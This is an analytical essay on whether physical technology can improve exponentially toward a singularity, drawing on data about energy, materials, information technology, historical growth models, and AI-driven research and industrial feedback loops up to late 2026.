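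The speed of light sets at least one certain limit on overall growth, because the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time. Sandberg concludes that any growth that depends on acquiring more resources must eventually slow to a polynomial rate. Cubic growth corresponds to a φ of two thirds, so it would still pass any finite threshold, though perhaps very late. Sandberg considers it less obvious that knowledge has an upper limit or depends so strongly on resources.

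### Doing more with less

Technology could also keep improving while its supply of matter and energy stays the same. Sandberg summarises an argument by Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, that wherever resources are limited, selection favours systems that do more with less. A firm that makes the same product with half the metal can undercut its rivals, who must copy it or go out of business. Over time, people become more efficient at using, processing and transporting matter, energy and information.

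Heylighen adds that this reduces "friction", allowing longer controlled chains of cause and effect. If each step of a process fails 1 per cent of the time, a chain of 69 steps has about an even chance of working. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chain can have 693 steps and the same chance of working. This bears directly on the capability definition because making a heart valve or a microchip takes a long series of operations. Steadily reducing the error per step would therefore gradually make more products possible, with no extra energy or raw material.

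The argument gives a good reason to expect improvement to continue through a shortage of resources, but it doesn't establish how fast. Competition doesn't guarantee that efficiency will rise by the same percentage every year, and the pressure to improve is weak wherever a resource is cheap. The room for improvement also varies enormously. Computers use billions of times Landauer's minimum energy, but an electric motor that turns 90 per cent of its power into motion can improve by only a ninth.

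## How fast technology's command of matter and energy has improved

To date the capability threshold, a forecaster needs a measure of command over matter and energy, and a record of how fast that command has grown. No measure is standard, but people have proposed the power a civilisation uses, the size of the smallest things it can control, the energy that flows through each kilogram of it, and how well its machines store, move and convert things.

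### Candidate measures

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced the measure based on power in 1964, when he sorted possible alien civilisations into three types. Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

where P is power in watts. A Type I civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts. Type II uses 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, and Type III uses 10³⁶ watts, which is on the scale of a galaxy. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so its K is 0.73.

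*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) puts growth in world power use at about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, reaching Type I, which requires 500 times as much power as today, would take ln 500 / ln 1.02, or roughly 310 years. At 1 per cent a year it would take about 625 years, and at 3 per cent about 210. With 2 per cent growth, waste heat could become a problem before Type I is reached, since Chaisson calculates that non-renewable energy use growing at that rate would warm the Earth's surface by about 3 degrees in about 280 years.

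Kardashev's scale measures all the power used, including what is wasted. An incandescent bulb turns only about 5 per cent of its electricity into light. Replacing it with a lamp that gives the same light using much less power improves the technology but lowers K.

In his book *Impossibility* (1998), the cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. The levels start with objects of their own size and continue through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to space and time. This scale is closer to what people mean by command of matter, but it doesn't measure quantity, so a laboratory that moves one atom an hour ranks as high as a factory that places 10²⁴ a second. People also haven't reached the levels in order, since physicists built a working nuclear reactor in 1942, thirty years before anyone spliced genes.

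Chaisson uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through a given mass each second, as a gauge of complexity for everything from galaxies to cities. Stars and galaxies range from a millionth to a hundredth of a watt per kilogram, and plants and animals from 0.1 to 10. For human societies he divides the energy people use by their body mass, which gives about 4 for hunter-gatherers, 10 for early farmers, 30 for the first industrial societies and 200 for today's developed countries. The rise from 30 to 200 took two centuries, an average of only about 1 per cent a year. The measure also gives odd results for single machines. A two-kilowatt kettle that weighs two kilograms when full can only boil water, but its energy rate density is 1,000, five times that of developed countries.

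Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, measure what machines achieve instead of what they consume. Their grid crosses matter, energy and information with five operations: transforming, transporting, storing, exchanging and controlling. A blast furnace transforms matter, a battery stores energy and a telephone transports information. Each measure divides something people want by something they must give up, such as watt-hours per kilogram or calculations per second per dollar. This is the best of the four approaches for judging the exponential argument, because it has natural units and its measures rise as efficiency improves. However, Koh and Magee measured only three operations, for information in 2006 and for energy in 2008, and gave no figures for matter.

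None of the four measures covers range or autonomy, which matter most to the general reading of the capability definition. The number of new compounds that chemists report each year is a partial measure of range. Llanos, Restrepo and colleagues (2019) found that this number grew by about 4.4 per cent a year between 1800 and 2015, doubling every 16 years. Chemists can make many more kinds of molecule than they once could, but a useless compound made once in a flask counts the same as a plastic made by the million tonnes.

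### Information against energy

For each of their measures, Koh and Magee collected the best performance that any machine had achieved at successive dates, in most cases over more than a century. They then fitted both a straight line and an exponential. The exponential was the better fit in every case, but the rates for information and energy were far apart:

| Operation | Information | Growth a year | Energy | Growth a year |
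|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Data per unit of volume | 20.8% | Energy per litre | 3.7% |
| Storage, by cost | Data per dollar | 26.2% | Energy per dollar | 3.1% |
| Transport | Bandwidth | 18.9% | Power times distance | 13.2% |
| Transport, by cost | Bandwidth times distance per dollar | 19.1% | Power times distance per dollar | 4.3% |
| Transformation | Calculations per second | 36.8% | Power per litre of engine | 4.6% |
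| Transformation, by cost | Calculations per second per dollar | 30.9% | Power per dollar | 6.4% |

Information technology improved six or seven times as fast as energy technology at storage and transformation, and 1.5 to 4 times as fast at transport. Over a century, growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies an ability by 19, and growth of 20 per cent a year multiplies it by about 80 million.

The fastest rate of improvement for energy is a little misleading. Power lines carry far more power over far greater distances than they did in 1889, but mostly because they are bigger and run at higher voltages, which makes them more expensive. Per dollar, they improved by only 4.3 per cent a year, and Koh and Magee consider even that estimate unreliable because construction costs were hard to find.

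Rates also varied widely among energy technologies that do the same job. The energy stored per kilogram rose by 14.8 per cent a year for capacitors and 2.8 per cent a year for batteries. Fast improvement can reflect a poor starting point, and even in 2005 capacitors stored only about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as the best batteries.

Koh and Magee point to two differences in physics and engineering to explain the gap. The second law of thermodynamics means that processing energy always wastes some of it, while Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that information can be sent without losing any. Information systems are also easier to divide into modules, so engineers can improve one part without redesigning the rest. In an engine, by contrast, a hotter flame affects the metal, the cooling and the exhaust. Koh and Magee reject the popular explanation that energy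 technology is older and has used up most of its potential, because most of the energy measures showed no sign of levelling off.

If this explanation is right, the gap will likely persist, because it comes from the nature of energy rather than from neglect by engineers. The same is probably true of matter, since a steelworks has to cope with heat, wear and weight, and its parts interact.

### Rates across many technologies

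*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) quotes and disputes Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that computers are to blame for people expecting it everywhere. The paper uses data on the unit cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It tests six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a past date and checking its forecasts against what happened later.

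The two most familiar formulas did almost equally well, with Wright's law slightly more accurate than Moore's. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two are hard to tell apart because production also tended to grow exponentially, and when it does, each law implies the other. But the difference matters for the exponential argument. If Wright's law is the true one, costs fall because people keep making more, and progress will slow when markets stop growing.

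Nagy and colleagues therefore have good evidence that exponential improvement is common outside computing. But they could use only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data on cost and output, which excludes most of those that failed early. Their study also measures only the cost of making things people already know how to make.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports a separate rate for each of 66 technologies in a similar collection. Costs fell by 39 per cent a year for transistors, 36 per cent for memory chips and 44 per cent for hard disks. No chemical's cost fell by more than about 11 per cent a year. Most fell by between 2 and 10 per cent, and even those figures may overstate the industry's progress, because much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972 and so covers the post-war boom in plastics. Aluminium became about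 2 per cent cheaper a year. Thirteen of the 66 technologies, including petrol, crude oil and gas pipelines, showed no statistically significant improvement. Nuclear electricity became more expensive, and coal cost about as much as it had in 1890.

DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs falling by 57 per cent a year. Sequencing uses enzymes, dyes and fluids, but it produces information, by reading tiny samples of molecules that already exist. It is therefore not a clear exception to the rule that physical technologies improve slowly.

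Slow rates are also harder to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond treat a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend, so every year's surprise permanently shifts the path. In its simplest version, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in natural logarithms, is

σ = K√(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly surprise and m is the number of years in the record. The first term in the brackets comes from surprises that accumulate, and the second from uncertainty about the trend itself. For transistors, the trend over twenty years would cut costs by a factor of about 22,000, with a typical error of a factor of 4. For aluminium, the trend would cut costs by a third, and the typical error is larger than the cut. Twenty years of progress in aluminium could easily amount to nothing, or to more than a halving of the price.

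### Predicted rates for nearly all patented technology

Researchers have measured performance over long periods for only a few dozen technologies. Measured improvement rates for 28 of them range from 3 to 65 per cent a year, according to a summary in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate rates for the rest from patents. They sorted more than five million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies, which cover 97 per cent of the patents that describe how something works.

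Their method relies on a pattern in 30 technologies whose rates were already known. Technologies improve faster when their patents are central in the network of citations, which means that many chains of citations between other patents run through them. The researchers score each technology's average centrality, X, from 0 to 1 and estimate its yearly rate of improvement as

r = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

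before a statistical correction. A technology of middling centrality, with X at 0.5, gets about 15 per cent a year, and every extra 0.1 multiplies the rate by almost 1.9.

The average improvement was 19 per cent a year, but a few very fast technologies raise it. More than 60 per cent of technologies improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year, and 83 per cent by less than 25 per cent. Only 201 of the 1,757 improve faster than 36.5 per cent a year, the rate for integrated circuits, and more than half of those 201 belong to computing and communications. The twenty fastest all involve software. MIT News reported that the rates in the version published in 2021 ranged from 2 per cent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216 per cent for systems that exchange information.

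The technologies that handle matter and energy are mostly among the slower to improve. Their estimated rates of improvement are 14 per cent a year for combustion engines, 13 per cent for batteries and fuel cells, 11 per cent for moulding plastics, 9 per cent for electric motors, 7 per cent for drugs and 6 per cent for enzyme reactions. The estimates are 43 per cent for semiconductor devices and 178 per cent for database systems.

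Even the slow estimates may be too high. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) gives measured rates for two of the same kinds of machine. Power per dollar in piston engines rose 7.1 per cent a year from 1896 to 1971, and power per kilogram in electric motors rose 2.9 per cent a year from 1881 to 1993. Singh and colleagues' figures are two and three times as high, respectively. The periods and exact technologies differ, so this doesn't refute the method, but it does suggest using the patent estimates to rank technologies rather than to set dates. On any of these figures, technologies that handle information have improved several times as fast as those that handle materials and energy.

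### Falling cost and new ability

The cost of solar power has fallen far more than its efficiency has risen. Farmer and Lafond calculate that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a 2,330-fold fall. The share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity has risen less than fourfold, from 6 per cent in Bell Laboratories' first practical silicon cell of 1954 to about 23 per cent in a good commercial module today. Chaisson puts the absolute limit for any solar device at about 70 per cent, so efficiency can improve at most about threefold from here.

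The price can fall much further than the efficiency can rise, because the price depends on factories, materials and labour. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of solar and wind power into parts, using about 20,000 data points from more than 60 countries. Since 1990, the cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar plant have both fallen by about 12 per cent a year. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by only 4 per cent a year, and the other costs of wind farms, which include installation and permits, haven't fallen.

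Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. In general, extrapolating from the fastest-improving component is unreliable because the slowest-improving one makes up a growing share of the total. If the trends continue, solar power would cost $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law it would cost $12 to $15, because the number of new panels cannot keep growing at its present rate. At that rate, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036.

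Battery prices have also fallen faster than the energy batteries store per kilogram has risen. Lithium-ion cells became about 13 per cent cheaper a year between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s. BloombergNEF's annual survey put the average battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, less than a ninth of what packs cost in 2010. The best battery in Koh and Magee's data for 2005 stored 190 watt-hours per kilogram, and good commercial lithium-ion cells now store about 300, an increase of 2.3 per cent a year, which is slightly below the trend since 1884.

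Even in chips, transistor density is now rising more slowly. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started volume production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and advertises a density about 15 per cent higher than its previous process achieved. The two processes came about two years apart, so density rose by about 7 per cent a year, compared with the 41 per cent a year needed to double every two years. Chip designers have partly compensated by joining chips together. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as its predecessor, the H100, but it consists of two pieces of silicon, each with only 30 per cent more transistors than the H100.

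How much room is left also varies from one technology to another:

| Technology | Typical or best level now | Physical limit | Improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, energy per operation | Billions of times Landauer's minimum for one bit | Landauer's minimum for every bit erased | At least many thousandfold |
| Batteries, energy per kilogram | About 300 watt-hours | About 3,500 watt-hours, for lithium reacting with oxygen | Twelvefold |
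| Solar modules, efficiency | About 23 per cent | About 70 per cent | Threefold |
| Iron and steel from ore, energy per tonne | About 20 gigajoules | About 7 gigajoules | Threefold |
| Gas-fired power stations, efficiency | About 64 per cent | About 85 per cent at present flame temperatures | One third |

Gas-fired power stations are close to their thermodynamic limit, and solar modules and steelmaking are within two doublings of theirs. Computing has far more room to improve than anything else in the table. The slower technologies could still improve in other ways, as a steelworks could become cheaper, cleaner or more flexible, but nobody can expect their efficiency to keep rising exponentially for long.

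A fall in price can create a new ability if price was the only obstacle. Cheap sequencing let doctors read the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people, which was already possible in principle but too expensive. But cheaper bricks do not bring anyone closer to making a heart valve, because nobody yet knows all the steps.

Cost can also hide improvement. Engine power per dollar hardly rose in the sixty years before Koh and Magee's study, and was the only one of their 14 measures of information and energy technology that clearly seemed to level off. They suggest that engines kept improving in ways this measure omits, because buyers and regulators began to demand better fuel economy, less noise and cleaner exhaust. Price is therefore a poor substitute for a direct measure of ability, and the direct measures for energy and materials mostly grow by a few per cent a year.

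### Rising effort and flattening energy use

Steady progress in a technology doesn't mean that each step remains equally difficult. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write the growth rate of a technology as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The density of chips doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, so its growth rate stayed roughly constant. The research effort behind each doubling, which they calculate by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages, rose 18-fold. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to an eighteenth, or by almost 7 per cent a year. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine. For the whole US economy, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

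Part of the 18-fold increase may have gone into better chip designs rather than smaller transistors, so the true decline could be smaller. But it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion. Improvements have become harder to find in nearly every field the study examined.

A defender of the exponential argument can reply that effort did rise enough, at least for chips, because better chips opened bigger markets, which paid for more research. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns includes this feedback loop. The reply explains the past well, but it makes premise 4 depend on a second exponential trend, in the people and money devoted to research. Another four decades at the old pace would require 18 times today's research effort, or more than 300 times that of the early 1970s. Rising wealth and more scientists in China and India could supply some of this. Population growth cannot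 supply much, because it is slowing almost everywhere.

Energy use per person is another sign of slowing. Americans used about 12 kilowatts each in the late 1970s, counting everything from petrol to factory fuel, and now use between 9 and 10. Use per person has also levelled off or declined in most other rich countries. The engineer J. Storrs Hall, in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, argues that this flattening is why transport and other physical technologies fell short of 1960s forecasts. Chaisson, however, expects energy use per person to keep rising for as long as human culture evolves.

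The American figures count against Chaisson's expectation, but they are weaker evidence for Hall's. Rich countries moved some heavy industry abroad, and their cars, lamps and boilers now do the same work with less energy. Koh and Magee found that the efficiency of lighting rose by 3.6 per cent a year over the long run, enough to halve the power a lamp needs every twenty years. Rich countries could therefore have become more capable while their energy use stayed flat, but energy use per head can't be used as evidence that their command of matter and energy has grown exponentially since the 1970s.

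### The countdown to the singularity

Kurzweil's most famous evidence for acceleration is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, with the time between events shrinking from billions of years to a decade or two.

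Some of this straightness comes from how the chart works. The next event on the list must also lie in the past, so the gap between two events can never be longer than the time since the earlier one, and no point can lie above the diagonal. People also tend to divide the past into periods that get longer the further back they go. If a historian with this habit chose events from 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, and so on, each gap would be nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, and the chart would be a perfect straight line. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have drawn the same line and found the gaps shrinking to nothing around 1500.

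Recent events crowd such lists because people know more about recent centuries, more records survive from them, and nobody yet knows which inventions will look minor in a thousand years. The chart gives the computer and the personal computer separate points, although they are only a few decades apart, but uses single points for whole families of animals. The biologist PZ Myers complained in 2009 that the chart mixes the branching of species with inventions as though they were steps in one process.

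To answer the charge that he had chosen events selectively, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists together, including ones based on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar. The trend remained, which shows that he did not create it by picking convenient events. Combining the lists does not remove the bias toward recent events, however, because all of them were compiled from the viewpoint of the late twentieth century.

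Modis had collected most of these lists himself. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he used 13 of them and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. He defined importance as the jump in complexity multiplied by the length of the stable period that followed, so a milestone followed by a stable period half as long must have brought twice the jump in complexity. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve, and preferred the logistic. By that curve, the rate of change had peaked by about the end of the twentieth century and would fall afterward.

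Modis's conclusion is no more secure than Kurzweil's, because it rests on the same lists and assumes that the events on them are equally important. Nobody can check that assumption, since there is no common unit for comparing the emergence of mammals with the invention of printing. His analysis is still useful because it shows that the data behind the countdown fit a slowdown about as well as a singularity. Neither man's curve measures command of matter, since most of the events happened before there was any technology.

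### Population, output and growth modes

World population and output have better units than milestones do, and they also grew faster than exponentially for a very long time. The hyperbola that von Foerster and his co-authors fitted to population, which pointed to infinity in November 2026, is what happens when a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993, which Sandberg summarises. It has three steps:

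- Technology A improves faster when there are more people to have ideas, so A grows at the rate BL, where L is the population and B is a constant.
- People have children until output per person falls to subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones.
- If output is proportional to (AL)^(1 − α), where α is between 0 and 1, keeping output per person fixed means that L must grow (1 − α)/α times as fast as A.

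Together these give dL/dt = B[(1 − α)/α]L², so L becomes infinite at a finite date. Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. When rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World at the end of the last ice age, all four regions had similar technology. By 1500 their level of technology followed the order of their populations, with the Old World the most advanced, then the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

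Kremer's equation stopped fitting the data after about 1970 because his second step no longer held. People had fewer children as they became richer. Population growth has since fallen below 1 per cent a year, whereas his equation predicts that it rises with every extra person.

Heylighen defends the larger trend. Biologists distinguish species that have many short-lived offspring from those that have few and invest heavily in each. He suggests that humanity has moved towards the second strategy, so that better education, rather than population growth, now drives technology. If so, output should have kept accelerating when population did not, but the economist Angus Maddison estimates that world output growth slowed from about 4.9 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 to about 3 per cent a year in the decades that followed.

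In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model that allows for chance to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the median case, output reached infinity in 2047, though he does not take the infinity literally. The figures for the distant past are mostly guesses about population multiplied by guesses about income, so they cannot show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or a series of jumps.

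The economist Robin Hanson argues that economic growth has sped up in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he found that three modes of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) fit two million years of estimated world output well. By the round figures he later used, output doubled every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred before a faster one took over.

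Hanson's account fits the decades since 1970 better, because it predicts steady growth within the industrial mode, but it is less precise about the future. If the next transition resembled the earlier ones, the economy would start to double every few weeks or days, perhaps within this century. Hanson calls this only a weak suggestion, and it is based on just two past transitions. World output is also at best an indirect measure of command over matter, because it includes services such as haircuts and legal work as well as goods such as steel.

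Still, the sequence suggests that the rates measured so far may not predict a new mode of growth. An observer in the year 1000 with perfect records would have found output doubling every 900 years and would have had no reason to expect factories. The slow growth of physical technology over the past century is good evidence about what human researchers and workers could achieve with the tools they had, but Hanson thinks the most likely cause of a new mode is machines that can replace those people.

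## Whether artificial intelligence can speed up physical technology

Engines, batteries and chemicals have mostly improved by a few per cent a year while people did the research and much of the manual work. Artificial intelligence could raise that rate by taking over the research and, through robots, the manual work. The exponential argument depends on this increase, because software improves quickly but only physical technology can cross the capability threshold.

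### From better software to more factories

The expected route from software to industry is a loop with six steps:

1. Better AI does more research.
2. More research produces better designs for materials, machines and processes.
3. Simulations and robots test the designs faster than people could.
4. Companies use the tested designs to build more and better factories and robots.
5. The factories and robots produce more chips and power stations.
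6. More computing and energy make AI better, and the loop starts again.

Economists describe the strength of a step by its elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. If five steps had an elasticity of 1 and the step from factories to energy had an elasticity of 0.2, a 10 per cent improvement in AI would lead, after one pass through the loop, to a further improvement of only about 2 per cent. A single weak step can therefore stall the loop, unless others have elasticities well above 1.

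In a much shorter loop, AI improves the algorithms that train the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could speed up on its own. AI might become extremely good at optimizing programs without getting much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Fast progress in software alone does not count as a singularity under the capability definition.

### When a loop sustains itself

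A loop can sustain itself only if each round yields at least as much as it consumes. To meet this condition, factories and robots must produce enough parts, energy and repairs over their working lives to replace themselves, and any output beyond that is growth.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a similar test for software, which is whether doubling research effort with a fixed number of chips at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, whose discoveries double the quality again. Otherwise, progress slows unless people keep adding chips or staff.

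Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition as a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Over ten development cycles, a small gain grows about sixfold if R is 1.2 and shrinks to about a tenth if R is 0.8. Progress can be fast even when R is below 1, as long as companies keep spending more. It can also look ordinary for a while after R passes 1, because the amplification is slow at first.

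The length of each cycle limits the speed of amplification. Burtsev finds that, however much research goes on at once, the extra progress cannot grow faster than (ln R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. With R at 1.5 and a cycle of six months, which might suit software, the extra progress doubles every ten months at best. With a cycle of five years, closer to the time needed to build a power station and the factories it supplies, it doubles every eight and a half years at best, so the loop through industry could sustain itself and still be slow.

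Feedback loops can also reinforce one another. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI capabilities raise economic output, which pays for more computing and data. Progress accelerates by itself when the combined strength of the software and economic loops exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade out alone, but two economic loops of 0.25 each would bring the total to 1.1.

An R of 1 is another candidate for a real threshold, and it is more precise than the capability threshold because the system's behaviour changes there. Passing it is a different event from reaching the capability threshold, though it might make that happen much sooner. Software can pass an R of 1 while chemistry and construction stay as they are, and an industry could sustain its own growth while making only a few products, as bacteria do.

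An R above 1 also does not guarantee endless growth. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a method nears its limits, so R can fall below 1 again. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues respond that it might not if ideas become harder to find or some input to the loop runs short.

### The case for an industrial explosion

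Vinge's 1993 essay gives a reason to expect machine-driven research to be fast even when it concerns the physical world. Natural selection has to build every design to test it. People can discard most bad ideas by imagining what would happen, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to gain a similar advantage over people.

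Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, extend the argument from research to production. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot-run factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with present physical technology and full automation of mental work, this system could copy itself about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology builds nearly any structure that physics allows.

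If the tenfold rise took three years and output then doubled every year, output would be about 10,000 times today's after 13 years (10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240). At 3 per cent annual growth, the same increase would take 312 years. If energy use on Earth kept pace with output, it would rise 60-fold in less than six years, and the waste heat would noticeably warm the planet.

Economic data give a similar doubling time. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) concludes from standard figures on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast the economy could grow if labour were free (Forethought interview, *How fast is post AGI growth*).

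In a simplified example, factories, mines and power stations worth $100 billion make $150 billion of goods a year and use up $50 billion of them as materials, fuel and spare parts. The remaining $100 billion would be enough to build a second set within a year. If the owners consumed half of it and reinvested the rest, the stock would grow by 50 per cent a year and double every 1.7 years. At present, most of such a surplus goes to workers and consumers, so very little is left for growth.

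Binder argues that competition would make it hard for anyone to choose slow growth, and that scarce raw materials aren't an absolute limit on growth. He also expects builders in a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. That makes sense because if industry doubles every year, everything standing today will be only a thirty-second of the total in five years, so there is little reason to build things to last fifty.

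Both estimates take for granted that AI and robots can do all the work. Construction time also matters more than a simple comparison of costs and output suggests. If new factories started work immediately and industry could double every year, then with a construction time of τ years its growth rate g would satisfy

g e^(gτ) = ln 2

Industry would double every two years if τ were two years, and about every three if τ were five. The slower rate would still be very fast, but a thousandfold increase would take three decades instead of one.

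### Work that cannot be hurried

Using AI to design a bridge faster doesn't make the concrete harden faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on design and analysis and 10 on waiting for a material to cure. If AI does the design and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If it does them a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if design and analysis took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so speeding them up can make the whole project at most ten times faster.

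This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. When a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

In much physical work, the slow part is far more than 10 per cent. The International Energy Agency found that mines that opened in the 2010s took more than 16 years on average to get from discovery to first production. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US power plants completed in 2023 typically waited nearly five years between requesting a grid connection and starting commercial operation. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later, in December, so faster design work could have saved at most two days.

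In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say they think such an explosion is possible and would bring extreme risks. The colleagues include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yet the group accepts that even AI that outperforms people in general might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval take time.

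Tasks that robots cannot do are another bottleneck. If people still had to do 1 per cent of the work in making each product, and their number and speed stayed the same, output could rise at most a hundredfold. That would still transform the world, and redesigning products to avoid the work that needs people could raise the limit.

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that experiments can run in parallel. If a thousand tests each take a year, running them side by side takes one year instead of a thousand. This works well for screening a long list of drugs or alloys. It helps less when each test depends on the result of the one before, since ten such tests still take ten years. Running a thousand tests at once also requires a thousand sets of equipment, which somebody has to build.

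Better simulation could reduce the number of tests. If one candidate in a hundred works, a laboratory needs a hundred tests on average to find a good one, but only ten if simulation raises the success rate to one in ten. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by what is known about the material, and much of that knowledge has to come from experiments. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about training data when they argue that AI can check a proof or a program almost at once, while progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback.

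Engineers can sometimes shorten the test itself. Many chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10-degree rise in temperature, so a coating that has to last 20 years might go through the same ageing in 15 months at a temperature 40 degrees higher. The results are wrong if the heat causes some other kind of damage.

These replies weaken the bottleneck argument but don't defeat it. Amdahl's law describes a process with fixed steps, but people usually change the steps once one of them holds up the rest. After the project shrinks from 100 days to 10, halving the curing time speeds it up as much as halving the time for everything else would have at the start. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which AI progress explodes despite such bottlenecks if both software and hardware research are automated fast enough. The important question for physical technology is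 whether people and machines can remove each new bottleneck faster than the next one appears, and nobody has measured that.

### AI progress in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest results on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length increases about tenfold every year.

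The same models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This weakness matters a lot for physical research, where it can take months to find out whether an idea was good.

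OpenAI's own records show fast improvement from a lower starting point. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks that AI agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work and that the gap is growing. The success rates support him on AI's present ability, since agents still fail to finish most of these tasks without help, but both rates at least doubled in seven months.

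In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the software loop already sustains itself, which requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The first number is about 1, because algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. The second is about 6.5, because a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent, on a scale where each index point multiplies capability by e. The third, how much more research gets done for each extra point, is the least certain. It has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to exceed 1.

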